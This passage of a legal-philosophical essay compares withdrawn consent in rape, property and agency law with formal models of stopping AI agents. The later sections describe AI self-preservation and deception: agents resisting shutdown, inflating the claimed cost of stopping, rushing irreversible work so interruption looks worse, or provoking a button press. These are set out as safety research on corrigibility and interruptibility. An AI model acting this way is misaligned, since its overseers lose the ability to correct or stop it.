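John's lawyers also argued that even if Laura withdrew her consent, a man should have a "reasonable amount of time" to stop, because intercourse arouses a "primal urge to reproduce" that he cannot be expected to quell at once. The California Supreme Court found no authority for this theory, and nothing in the rape statute that entitled a man to persist after a woman withdrew her consent. The court added that John had ample time anyway, since he continued for at least four or five minutes after Laura first said she had to go home.

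Brown complained that the majority had not explained how quickly the defendant would have had to stop, and suggested ten seconds, thirty seconds or a minute as possible limits. The majority did not need to choose one, because several minutes is longer than all three.

The remark about ample time caused confusion in a Kansas case, *State v. Bunyard*. A young woman testified that she had told Josiah Bunyard to stop after intercourse began in the back of his car, and that he continued for five to ten minutes. Bunyard said that she had consented throughout. The Kansas Court of Appeals held that continuing after consent is withdrawn can be rape, but added that five to ten minutes was "beyond a reasonable time" to stop. It cited *John Z.* in support, although the California judges had rejected the idea that a man is entitled to a reasonable time.

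In 2006 the Kansas Supreme Court noticed this mistake and adopted the rule anyway. It rejected the primal urge theory, but held that a defendant should have a reasonable time to act after the other person withdraws consent and tells him so. Jurors were to judge what was reasonable from the facts of each case, including how the other person had withdrawn consent. Justice Luckert, dissenting on the question of time, wrote that judges should not invent "a defense allowing a reasonable time in which to commit rape". The court ordered a new trial for Bunyard because of the prosecutor's misconduct.

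Under the 2006 rule, a man's reasonable time to stop began only after his partner had communicated her withdrawal of consent. The judges' attention to how she withdrew it suggests that they had in mind the moment he may need to hear her and realise that she means it, but he has presumably understood her by the time the period begins. He then needs only a second or two to stop moving and withdraw, and the judges invited jurors to allow him much more than that. In property law a guest gets a reasonable time to leave because she has to walk to the door, but a man in Bunyard's position had no comparable distance to cover.

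The Kansas Supreme Court abandoned the rule eight years later. Ira Flynn and a woman the judges called A.S. had driven out to a country road in September 2007. She testified that he had forced her repeatedly and caught her twice when she tried to run. He testified that she had consented until she said, "No. Just stop. No. Not here on the ground." He said he "slowed down" but went on for "30 seconds, a minute, maybe two" because he wasn't sure she was serious, and stopped when she told him again. The jury acquitted him of five charges and convicted him only of the rape alleged to have taken place on the ground, and the trial judge sentenced him to 186 months in prison.

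In *State v. Flynn* (2014), the Kansas Supreme Court held that the reasonable-time rule had no basis in the rape statute or in the decisions that were supposed to support it. The court still reversed Flynn's conviction, because the trial judge had not explained the law on withdrawn consent to the jury. When jurors hear evidence that consent was withdrawn, the judge must tell them that continuing can be rape, but only if the woman withdrew her consent and communicated this to the defendant, and he then continued "through compulsion".

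The ruling in Flynn's case is therefore less strict than it first appears. The judges wrote that continuing by compulsion makes the act rape, "not the offender's failure to immediately respond". By his own account, Flynn ignored a clear request to stop for up to two minutes, but a jury that believed him would still have to decide whether he used force or fear. The new rule removes the unspecified amount of time the old one gave him to stop, but it may still protect a man who continues without force or fear, however long he continues.

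The defendant's lawyer in *State v. Ford*, which the Kansas Supreme Court decided in 2025, misunderstood the change. The lawyer had told the trial judge that *Flynn* merely refined the earlier rule, because "sometimes you can't just stop on a dime". The lawyer apparently took "compulsion" to mean the man's own urge, but the judges had meant the pressure he puts on the woman. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld Marlon Ford's conviction because the jury had not believed his claim that the woman consented at first.

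The court did not decide whether Kansas jurors should still hear the explanation about withdrawn consent when the alleged offence took place after 1 July 2011. Since then, it has not been a defence in Kansas that the man did not know, or have reason to know, that the woman did not consent. If she also no longer has to communicate her withdrawal, a man could perhaps be guilty of continuing before he could have known that she wanted him to stop. That would be unfair to him, but the prosecution would still have to prove force or fear, and a man who forces a woman to continue is seldom unaware that she objects.

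### Five seconds in Maryland

Of these cases, State v. Baby has the shortest interval between the withdrawal of consent and the end of the act. In December 2003, Maouloud Baby asked an 18-year-old woman, whom the judges called J.L., to have sex with him in her car. She agreed, as long as he stopped when she told him to. She testified that it hurt, that she yelled at him to stop and pushed him, and that he kept going for "about five or so seconds". Baby testified that he never managed to begin and gave up as soon as she sat up, which he took to mean stop.

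It is doubtful that J.L. consented. Baby's friend had just had intercourse with her after she told them both to stop, and she testified that they had said she could leave only when they were done. But the jurors evidently considered that she might have consented, because they asked whether it is rape if a woman consents, changes her mind and the man continues to the end. The next morning they asked, "If at any time the woman says stop is that rape?" The trial judge answered that this was for them to decide, and they convicted Baby of rape.

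The Court of Appeals of Maryland held that continuing by force or the threat of force after a woman withdraws consent may be rape. It also held that the trial judge should have told the jurors this, and sent the case back for a new trial. The court did not say whether five seconds is enough or adopt a reasonable-time rule.

J.L.'s condition should affect how much time Baby could claim. She had agreed with him in advance what "stop" would mean, as a dentist and patient agree on a raised hand, so he had little excuse for being unsure what it meant. On the included-terms account from the balloon case, her permission included a promise of an immediate stop, so it did not allow him a few more seconds. His conduct during the five seconds also matters. If her evidence is right, he kept pushing, which is different from being slow to withdraw.

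### What jurors have asked

Like the jury in Baby, the juries in Way, Battle, Robinson and Siering interrupted their deliberations to ask whether intercourse that began with consent can become rape. The five cases came from four states, and each jury was unsure of the answer after hearing all the evidence and the judge's instructions on the law.

These notes are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire about an imagined case, because the jurors were deciding whether to send someone to prison. However, we know about the notes only because the judges' answers led to appeals, so they can't show what proportion of jurors are unsure. They also don't show what the jurors would have decided without help, since some may have been certain that the man was guilty and wanted the judge to persuade a colleague.

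Flynn's verdict is slightly more informative, because the jurors convicted him on the only charge where he himself admitted that A.S. had told him to stop. They may have accepted his account of the rest of the night and thought that continuing for a minute or two after that was rape. Or they may have disagreed about A.S.'s evidence and compromised. A judge who leaves the question unanswered leaves jurors to decide a point of law that appeal judges have disputed for decades.

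### What the statutes provide

Legislators in several countries have answered the jurors' question. Their laws differ mainly in how the person must show that she has changed her mind.

| Law | Provision on withdrawal | How the person must withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Criminal Code, section 273.1 | There is no consent if someone who agreed to the activity expresses a lack of agreement to continue | By words or conduct |
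| Illinois (2003) | Someone who consents at first has not consented to anything that happens after she withdraws consent during the act | Not specified |
| England and Wales, Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 79 | Penetration is "a continuing act from entry to withdrawal" | Not specified |
| Scotland, Sexual Offences (Scotland) Act 2009 | Consent can end before or during the conduct, and conduct that continues afterwards is without consent | Not specified |
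| North Carolina (2019) | An act is against a person's will if it takes place after she revokes consent | In a way that would cause a reasonable person to believe she has revoked it |
| New South Wales (in force 2022) | Consent can end at any time, and activity after that is without consent | By words or conduct |
| France (2025) | Consent must be free, informed, specific, prior and revocable | Not specified |

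None of these provisions allows time to stop. The Scottish and New South Wales wording comes closest to ruling it out, because any activity that continues after consent is withdrawn is without consent from that moment. The New South Wales law uses the phrase "reasonable time" about checking for consent, not stopping. A man's belief that his partner consents is not reasonable if he did nothing to find out, either at the time or within a reasonable time beforehand.

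The English provision, section 79, treats penetration as a continuing act. It doesn't mention consent, but the rest of the Act requires the other person's consent to the penetration, and that requirement now applies until the penetration ends. According to LawTeacher's *Kaitamaki v R* (2018), a case summary for students, section 79 gives the Privy Council's principle a statutory basis. French legislators instead described consent as revocable without defining how long the act lasts, so French judges may still have to explain why continuing after consent is revoked is itself an act of rape. They are unlikely to decide otherwise, because a power to revoke consent would be of little use if it ended when the act began.

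North Carolina changed its law forty years after Way. Rubin explains in *"No" Will Mean "No" in North Carolina* that the new law applies different tests to consent that was never given and consent that was withdrawn. If the claim is that a woman never consented, the prosecutor must prove that she actually did not. If she consented and then changed her mind, the prosecutor must prove that a reasonable person would have believed she had revoked her consent. A sincere change of mind that nobody could have noticed is therefore not enough. This is similar to Dougherty's view that consent is behaviour and not just a state of mind.

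The prosecutor must also still prove force. As Rubin notes, North Carolina courts have held that a sexual act without consent is not in itself forcible. A 2017 bill would have removed the force requirement when someone continues after the other person revokes consent, but it did not become law. The title of Rubin's article is therefore a little optimistic, because although "no" now ends a person's consent in North Carolina, someone who ignores it is guilty of forcible rape only if he also uses or threatens force.

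### The contrast with medicine

A patient who sues for battery after saying stop must often prove that stopping was medically feasible. No court in these sexual cases required similar proof, because stopping sex does not endanger the person who objects, whereas stopping an operation partway through can. Stopping may disappoint or frustrate her partner, but that does not justify using her body against her will.

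In medicine, the time between a patient's objection and the safe stopping point exists for the patient's benefit. The reasonable time that John Z. and Bunyard asked for would have benefited only themselves. No version of the feasibility condition would protect a surgeon either if he continued for five minutes after an objection because he found the operation interesting.

The rules also differ on how clearly a person must object. Under the Georgia test, a patient's words must be open to no other inference, while in North Carolina a reasonable person need only have believed that the woman revoked her consent. More clarity is therefore required of a patient seeking damages than of a woman whose evidence could send a man to prison. Part of the explanation is that the prosecutor must prove everything beyond reasonable doubt, and often has to prove force too. The difference is also reasonable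 because a patient may cry out in pain and still want the operation, which she expects to do her good. A doctor who hears her has some reason to think she wants him to continue, and much more reason than someone whose partner cries out in pain.

In rare cases, stopping sex safely does take time. If a woman has let her partner tie her up and then says stop, he has to untie her, and he may need to support her weight while he does. This is winding up, like bringing down the balloon. He may touch her as much as freeing her requires, but he may not continue the sex in the meantime.

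In ordinary cases the man needs only enough time to notice the woman's objection and react to it. If she shouts "stop", that takes a second or two. If she goes quiet or says she ought to be getting home, he may take longer to realise what she means, but he can pause and ask, "Do you want to stop?" It then hardly matters how long he takes to understand her, because he has not continued in the meantime.

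## Property and agency law on permission revoked partway

English lawyers call permission to be on someone else's land a licence. A visitor who gave nothing in return for it has a bare licence, which the occupier can withdraw at any time without notice. But according to *Licences and Proprietary Estoppel*, a textbook chapter, the visitor must then be allowed a reasonable time to leave. In *Robson v Hallett* (1967), someone attacked a police sergeant who had just been told to leave a house. The attacker's conviction stood because the sergeant was not yet a trespasser. Lord Justice Diplock said the sergeant was entitled to go "out of the front door, down the steps and out of the gate", provided he didn't dawdle.

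The time to leave comes from the judges and not really from the householder's consent, since she must allow it even if she insists that she never agreed to any such period. The rule does look like the included-terms account of the balloon flight, and Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, said that a reasonable time "must be implied". But the judges could have defended it more simply by pointing out that nobody can leave instantly.

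A reasonable time to leave varies widely. *Don't try this at home* (2016), a post on the housing-law blog Nearly Legal, quotes the Court of Appeal's remarks on this in *Gibson v Douglas*. An unwanted caller at the front door has minutes, while the Earl of Macclesfield got two years to leave a castle where he had lived as a licensee for about ten. In *Minister of Health v Bellotti* (1944), a week was too short for wartime evacuees from Gibraltar living in requisitioned flats.

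The earl's two years also allowed him to do more than wind up his stay. He could go on living in the castle until the time ran out, whereas the sergeant could use his few minutes only to walk to the gate.

In *The Canadian Pacific Railway Company v. The King* (1931), the Privy Council explained why a licensee might need a longer period after revocation. The company had put up telegraph poles along hundreds of miles of a government railway, at first mostly without permission, and the government had tolerated them for years. The judges held that the government could revoke the resulting licence, but not simply by suing. It had to name a future date that left the company time to remove the poles and rebuild the line elsewhere. They reasoned that a licensee should have "breathing space" to make other arrangements if a sudden revocation would leave him unable to meet obligations he had taken on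 to others. The public would also suffer from a sudden revocation because it relied on the telegraph.

Giving someone a long time to leave can be hard on the person who withdraws permission. Mr Gibson had lived in Mrs Douglas's home for several years when she went into hospital with dementia. She reportedly accused him of violence and did not want to go home while he was there. The police removed him the same day. The Court of Appeal thought that a man in his position would typically have weeks to leave, but this did not affect the outcome, because he had sued her son, who had not carried out the eviction. If her accusations were true, those weeks would have kept her out of her own home for his convenience. Such a rule may be acceptable for a house, but nobody would accept it for permission to touch someone's body.

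### A guest sent out into the cold

On the evening of 23 January 1905, cattle buyer Orlando Depue came to the Flatau family's farm in Minnesota, seven miles from his home. It was too dark to value the cattle, so he asked to stay the night. The elder Flatau refused but invited him to supper. Depue later testified that after the meal he fainted, fell to the floor and asked again to stay. The Flataus denied the fall and the second request. Flatau's son helped Depue into his sleigh and, seeing that he could not hold the reins, threw them over his shoulders and started the horses towards home. A farmer found Depue by the road the next morning, nearly frozen to death, and he lost several fingers.

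The trial judge dismissed Depue's claim, but in *Depue v. Flatau* (1907) the Minnesota Supreme Court sent it back for a jury to decide. The judges accepted that passers-by have no general legal duty to help a sick stranger. But Depue was a guest who fell ill in the Flataus' house, and they went beyond failing to help him by sending him out alone. That was wrongful if they knew how ill he was. The judges compared a Kentucky case in which railway workers ordered a drunken man off the tracks and, about forty minutes later, ran him over while moving trains. Ordering him to leave was not enough when they had reason to expect he was still there.

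Depue's case is only partly about revoking permission, because his invitation was for supper, and supper was over. The judges also relied on negligence, so they did not need to say exactly when his licence ended. They said the Flataus had no absolute duty to keep him overnight, but that a jury should consider whether the family could have sent word to his friends or to neighbours. The family could still end his visit, but not in a way that put him in danger.

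In *Depue*, the danger fell on the visitor, whereas in surgery it falls on the patient who objects. The case therefore supports making someone wait for another person's safety. Thomson similarly thought you should let the violinist use your kidneys if he needed them for an hour. But keeping a sick man on the sofa is a small burden, much smaller than having him connected to your kidneys.

### When an agent's authority ends

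Suppose a client asks her broker to sell her shares in one company for £50,000 and buy shares in another with the money. After he has made the sale but before he makes the purchase, she phones and says "stop". A visitor told to leave her land would have time to go but no right to carry on with what he came to do. If the same rule applied to the broker, he could put the money in her account and confirm the sale, but he could not buy the new shares.

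Agency law, the law of people who act for others, leads to the same result more directly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent has authority to take a step only if he reasonably believes, when he takes it, that the principal wants him to. Section 3.10 lets the principal revoke this authority whatever they agreed, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. The broker's authority to buy therefore ends during the phone call. If he had bought the new shares a minute before he had notice that she had changed her mind, the purchase would have been authorised and she would have to pay for it.

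Williston explained in *The Law Of Contracts* that revocation ends an agent's authority even when it breaks a contract with the agent, such as a promise not to revoke. If the client had promised to use this broker for a year, the broker could claim damages for the business he lost, but he could not insist on making the purchase. Dougherty made a similar point about Jessica on the cliff and a promise not to back out.

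Under section 3.09, authority also ends, even if the client never says "stop", when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that she would no longer agree to what he is about to do. This is a much lower standard than the Georgia test sets for patients. If the client says "I'm really not sure about this any more", a broker who buys anyway takes a risk that he could avoid by asking one question. The lower standard suits his work because a pause usually does little harm and he rarely has to tell an expression of pain from a withdrawal of consent.

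Once the broker's authority has ended, he should cancel any purchase order nobody has yet accepted, tell the client what he has sold, and keep the proceeds safe for her. He would normally keep his commission on the sale and could ask her to reimburse expenses he properly incurred before she called. He earns nothing for the purchase he didn't make, unless their contract says otherwise.

Other people may not know that she has revoked his authority. Section 3.11 therefore preserves apparent authority, which lasts as long as a third party can reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal. If the broker buys anyway from a seller who had reason to believe he still acted for her, she may have to honour the deal and then claim against him. If she isn't bound, he may be liable to the seller, because an agent who claims authority he lacks can owe the other side compensation, as Singapore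 Law Watch explains.

The main exception is a power given as security. Suppose the client borrows from a bank and gives it the power to sell her shares if she does not repay. She can't cancel that power before the bank uses it, unless they agreed that she could. The bank holds the power for its own protection, so it isn't really her agent. Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023) contains a similar exception, under the older name of a power "coupled with an interest". A broker can't rely on this exception merely because he hopes to earn commission on the purchase, since almost every paid agent would then be impossible to dismiss.

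### Finishing urgent business

The French and German civil codes contain explicit duties to carry on with unfinished business. Both codes let the principal revoke a mandate, an agreement to look after someone else's affairs, at any time. Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024) reproduces the French text of 1804, which already lists revocation first among the ways a mandate ends.

The best-known French duty is in article 1991 of the Civil Code, which requires an agent whose principal dies to complete what he has begun if there is *péril en la demeure*, meaning danger in delay. Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1991 of the French Civil Code* mistranslates the phrase as "peril in the house".

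| Provision | Situation | What the person must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| French article 1991 | The principal has died and delay is dangerous | The agent must complete what he has begun |
| French article 2010 | The agent has died | His heirs must tell the principal and meanwhile do what her interests require |
| French articles 1301 and 1301-1 | Someone chooses to manage another person's affairs without her knowledge, or without her opposition | He must continue until she or her successor can take over |
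| German section 671 | The agent resigns | He must leave the principal time to make other arrangements, unless he has an important reason not to |
| German section 672 | The mandate ends because the principal has died or lost capacity, and delay is dangerous | The agent must continue until her heir or legal representative can take over |
| German section 673 | The mandate ends because the agent has died | His heir must tell the principal, and must continue for a time if delay is dangerous |
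| German section 674 | The mandate ends other than by revocation, and the agent neither knows nor should know | For his benefit, the mandate counts as continuing |
| German sections 677 to 681 | Someone manages another person's affairs without a mandate | He must follow her interests in light of her actual or presumed wishes, tell her as soon as he can, and wait for her decision unless delay is dangerous |

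German mandates are unpaid, but section 675 applies most of these rules to paid work such as the broker's.

None of these provisions plainly allows an agent to continue after a living principal has told him to stop. Most deal with a principal who has died or does not know what is happening, or with an agent who has died or resigned. In those cases somebody has to look after the business until a person with authority can decide what to do with it, whereas a principal who is on the phone can decide for herself.

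Section 674 expressly leaves out revocation, but this supports the point less than it seems to. A German revocation takes effect only when it reaches the agent, so the drafters had less need to protect an agent who had not heard of it. The French code protects him under a more general rule that whatever an agent does before he learns that his mandate has ended is valid (Petroff Law Firm, *Article 2008 of the French Civil Code*). Neither rule helps a broker who has heard his client say stop.

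The provisions on managing someone's affairs without a mandate are more informative. French article 1301 covers only a person who acts without the owner's opposition. Under German section 678, someone who should have realised that the owner did not want him to step in must pay for any resulting damage, even if he did the work carefully. The owner's wishes are irrelevant under section 679 only if a duty that she owes in the public interest, or a legal duty to support someone, would otherwise not be met in time. A neighbour might rely on this exception to prop up her wall before it falls into the street. The exception protects passers-by and dependants, but it does not create a general right to override the owner's decisions for her own good.

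The broker has a better argument for continuing under section 665 of the German Civil Code. An agent may depart from the principal's instructions if he can reasonably assume that she would approve if she knew the facts. He must first tell her that he plans to do so and wait for her answer, unless delay is dangerous. Perhaps the client said "stop" because she believed that the broker had not sold anything yet. If the line went dead before he could correct her, and a serious loss was minutes away, he might argue that her instruction rested on a mistake and that she would want him to finish.

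This argument works only if she was giving an instruction within a mandate that she meant to keep. If she was ending the mandate, he has no instructions left to interpret. He also needs good evidence that she would approve, since she last told him to stop. A rising share price would seldom be enough, because she might prefer to keep the cash. He would have a much stronger case if she had contracted to deliver the new shares to someone else that afternoon. When he can reach her, he should tell her that he has already sold and ask whether she still wants him to stop.

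If she had died straight after the sale, article 1991 might require a French broker to finish by buying the new shares, but only if delay would be dangerous. The broker would have to judge that, and the chance that the shares will cost more tomorrow hardly seems to qualify. Her heirs may also need the money for something else.

### Lawyers dismissed partway

Lawyers have more detailed rules about withdrawing than most agents do. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct are not binding by themselves, but most American states have adopted some version of them. Under Model Rule 1.16, a lawyer must withdraw if the client dismisses her. According to the official commentary, the client can dismiss her without good reason, though he may still have to pay for the work she has done.

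She must also take reasonable steps to protect his interests when she leaves. The rule's examples include giving him notice, allowing him time to hire another lawyer, handing over papers that belong to him and refunding fees she has not earned. According to the commentary, she must do what she reasonably can to limit the harm even if he dismissed her unfairly. These steps help him go on without her, and none requires her to finish the case first.

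If a client dismisses his lawyer at four o'clock and his time to appeal runs out at midnight, she should tell him about the deadline and give him whatever he needs to file. If he says he doesn't want to appeal, she should not file. If she cannot reach him, the position is less clear. Filing a short notice of appeal might preserve his choice, since he could later abandon the appeal but could not revive one lost by missing the deadline. But he may have dismissed her because she kept urging him to appeal.

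Rule 1.16 also covers a lawyer who needs a court's permission to withdraw. If a client dismisses her during a trial, a new lawyer might need weeks to prepare while witnesses and the other side wait. The judge can order her to continue, and she must obey even if she has good cause to leave. The client still decides certain matters, such as whether to settle a civil case or plead guilty in a criminal one.

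In this situation the judge decides whether the lawyer must continue the work. This is an advantage over the feasibility condition in medicine, which leaves the first judgement to the surgeon. But it depends on having a judge who already knows the case and can hear both sides. The broker has nobody comparable to ask in the middle of a trade. Like a dismissed lawyer, he can still send the client her records and tell her about any deadline the purchase was supposed to meet.

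### Who pays for the interval

Sometimes a person is right to carry on after permission has ended but must still pay for the resulting damage. In the Minnesota Supreme Court case *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at a dock when a violent storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, and it pounded against the dock and damaged it. The court accepted that this was good seamanship but made the shipowner pay, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

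The decision supports Feinberg's view of the hiker in the cabin. Like the hiker, the shipowner was protecting something of his own, so the ruling does not suggest that a surgeon must pay a patient for closing her artery after she says stop.

The same question arises if the new shares rise by 2 per cent, from £50,000 to £51,000, while the client is making up her mind. If she then goes ahead, she has to find the extra £1,000 herself, because the broker only did as she asked. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law prevents principals from using agents to escape the consequences of their own choices. That seems fair here, provided the broker told her promptly that he had already sold.

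If the broker ignores her and buys anyway, and the shares then fall by 2 per cent, she can try to recover the £1,000 loss from him. If they rise, she can usually approve the purchase afterwards and keep the gain. A broker who continues against instructions therefore risks a loss with no right to any profit, so he has a strong reason to stop and ask.

This works because the broker has money and she can sue him for it. An AI agent that owns nothing would have no such incentive unless its operator had to pay. Rules of this kind show how courts and legislators divide the losses from stopping or not stopping between people who can sue and be paid. They are a poorer guide to what anyone should do when money can't repair the harm, as when Orlando Depue lost his fingers.

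## Formal models of stopping an AI agent

A client can sue a broker who ignores her instruction to stop, but the designers of an AI agent must give it some other reason to comply. Researchers use formal models to study how to do this.

In most of these models the agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Such an agent tends to resist being switched off even if it has no instinct for survival. A robot that maximises its chance of fetching the coffee will avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch anything once it is off.

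### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is trying to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what she wants. The robot is considering an action whose value to her, U, may be positive or negative, while switching off is worth zero. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

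Suppose U is equally likely to be +10 or −10, and she knows which. Acting immediately and switching off both have an expected value of 0. If the robot waits, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10, for an expected value of 5. In general, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the expected value and max means the larger of two numbers. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the best the robot can do without her. The robot therefore never gains by disabling the switch, and it loses by doing so if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

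The robot benefits from waiting because it learns something about U from the human's decision. If a random event such as lightning were equally likely to switch it off, the robot would have no reason to leave itself able to be switched off that way.

This argument assumes that the human decides well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. To use numbers that are not theirs, suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that U is +10 rather than −10. Acting immediately is then worth 8. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting for her decision is worth 9 − 10q, so the robot should wait only if she is wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. If the robot is 99 per cent sure, it should wait only if she is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

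Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for a robot whose beliefs about U, the action's value to the human, follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait is σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C), where π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive is stronger when the robot is more uncertain about U and weaker when the human's choices depend little on U.

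Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot very uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people have limited rationality, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

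The original game and the signalling version each have a single round, but a principal who interrupts an agent has usually given it instructions before and may give it more. In the original game, the principal's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

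### Adding a cost of stopping

In the game the robot waits before it acts, so a value of zero for stopping is reasonable, but stopping an action already under way can do harm. The following extension is an illustration and does not come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Let c be the harm done by stopping, so that stopping is worth −c. Deferring to a human who knows both U and c is then worth E[max(U, −c)], which is at least as good as always finishing or always stopping.

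For example, an agent might have moved half of a company's customer records to new software when the manager has to decide whether to stop it. Stopping would leave the records split between two systems, which would cost £30,000 to sort out, so c is 30 in thousands of pounds. The manager knows whether the new software suits the company, but the agent thinks the chances are even. Finishing is worth +10 if the software suits the company and −10 if it doesn't.

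A manager who thinks that stopping causes no loss will stop the agent if the software is unsuitable. She then loses 30 to avoid losing 10, and the expected value is (10 − 30)/2, or −10. If the agent tells her how large the loss from stopping is, she lets it finish whether or not the software is suitable, and the expected value returns to 0.

Now suppose unsuitable software would do much more damage, so finishing is worth either +10 or −60. If the agent finishes regardless, the expected value is −25. If it defers to her, she stops it when the software is unsuitable, accepting a loss of 30 to avoid one of 60, and the expected value is −10.

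| What the agent does | U is +10 or −10 | U is +10 or −60 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes regardless | 0 | −25 |
| Stops without asking | −30 | −30 |
| Defers without telling her the cost | −10 | −10 |
| Tells her the cost and defers | 0 | −10 |

In both cases, no other approach does better than telling her the cost and leaving the choice to her, so the agent can do this even if it doesn't know how bad unsuitable software would be. Under British guidance, clinicians should give patients the same kind of explanation.

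The agent must also be honest about the loss from stopping. If it claimed a loss of 100, the manager would let it finish even when finishing was worth −60, and the expected value would fall back to −25. An agent that really maximised her utility would have no reason to exaggerate, but one that developers had rewarded for completing tasks might, and she would find its estimate hard to check.

Asking before moving any records would be better still, because stopping at that point carries no penalty. Deferring would then be worth 5 in both cases, an improvement of 5 in the first and 15 in the second. But this assumes the manager can already tell whether the software is suitable, and she may only find out when she sees some records in it. Moving a few records before asking might be the best compromise.

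### Learning not to avoid the button

Interruptions can also change what an agent learns by trial and error. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a bigger reward by going outside to carry boxes in. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot loses its reward each time, so it may learn to stay inside, although nobody wanted it to.

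"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour that isn't part of its task. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as if it would never be interrupted again. The paper proves that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property under certain conditions. Q-learning estimates the value of the best available next action, whatever the agent actually does next. A similar method called Sarsa learns from the actions the agent actually takes, including those forced on it by interruptions, so it needs a small change to be safely interruptible.

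The proof requires the button to fail sometimes so that the agent explores enough, although the probability that a press works rises towards one. This may be acceptable for a robot in training, but a person who tells a working agent to stop needs it to stop the first time.

Designers can specify what the robot does when interrupted. For example, it might step back from a cliff instead of halting immediately, which is a simple form of winding up. But a robot that acts as though nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to stay close to a point where it can stop safely. Orseau and Armstrong raise a version of this problem in their conclusion. If an agent has notice of an interruption at two in the morning, it should arrange its work so that the interruption does little harm. They think this may need "a completely different solution".

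### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets a broader standard than not learning to avoid interruption. A *corrigible* agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure any agents it creates are corrigible too.

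One formal model of stopping an AI agent covers a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Until the button is pressed, it should pursue its normal goal. Any agents it builds should obey the button too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later summarized the problem as designing agents that shut down when told, don't try to influence the button, and are otherwise competent.

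The obvious approach is to reward the agent for its normal work if nobody presses the shutdown button and for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this can give the agent a reason to prevent the button press or to cause it. If the agent expects a reward of 100 from its normal work and only 40 from shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. Raising the shutdown reward to 150 gives it a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. At exactly 100, the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button.

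Carey and Everitt argue in *Human Control* (2023) that an indifferent agent may fail to maintain equipment it needs only for shutting down, because it plans as though the instruction to shut down will not come. They discuss an alternative, *causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent plans both for being told to shut down and for not being told to, and gives the two cases fixed weights that its actions can't change. It therefore has a reason to prepare for being stopped but no reason to make a stop more or less likely. Similarly, a good surgeon keeps clamps ready in case the patient objects, but doesn't try to influence whether the patient does.

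Soares and colleagues assume that programmers can specify what shutting down means. They admit in a footnote that this is unrealistic and that defining safe shutdown is itself a difficult problem. When an action is already under way, most of the difficulty of stopping it lies in defining safe shutdown.

### When shutting down is itself harmful

Carey and Everitt go some way towards addressing this problem. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

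1. Obedience: the agent shuts down properly whenever the human asks.
2. Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human asks whenever carrying on would be worse for her than shutting down, for example by not deceiving her.
3. Caution: the expected utility of shutting the agent down is not negative.

The third condition is needed because an obedient agent can avoid shutdown by making it too harmful to stop. In the customer records example, the manager lets the agent finish when U is −10 because stopping it would be worse, at −30. The agent hasn't disobeyed or misled her, yet she would have been better off if it had never started. An agent that aimed to finish could hurry through the first half of the records before she looked. It would fail the test of caution, since stopping it would leave her worse off than if it had never started.

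Caution seems too strict a requirement for some useful work. Carey and Everitt suggest treating a long task as a series of shutdown problems, one for each moment. If an agent had to be cautious at every moment, it could never perform surgery, because abandoning an operation with an artery open would be disastrous.

Whether the surgical agent can be both obedient and cautious depends on what counts as shutting down. Carey and Everitt note that just switching off a system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous. They say an agent should ideally stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". If shutting down includes closing the artery, the surgical agent could be both. But a designer who defines shutting down too broadly could let the agent complete the operation and call that obedience, much as an unscrupulous surgeon might stretch the idea of winding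 up.

In practice, an agent could check vigilance and caution exactly only if it knew the human's true utility function, in which case it would have much less need of her instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training agents to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

### Four classes of action

The harm from stopping an agent depends largely on what it has already done. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes a theory of agents that accept new instructions while they work. It distinguishes the agent's context and beliefs, which software can always restore to an earlier point, from the state of the world. It sorts actions into four classes by their effect on the world.

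| Class | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Does not change the world | Reading a file, searching a database |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but another action makes the result acceptable under the new instructions | Sending an email and then a correction, cancelling a booking for a fee |
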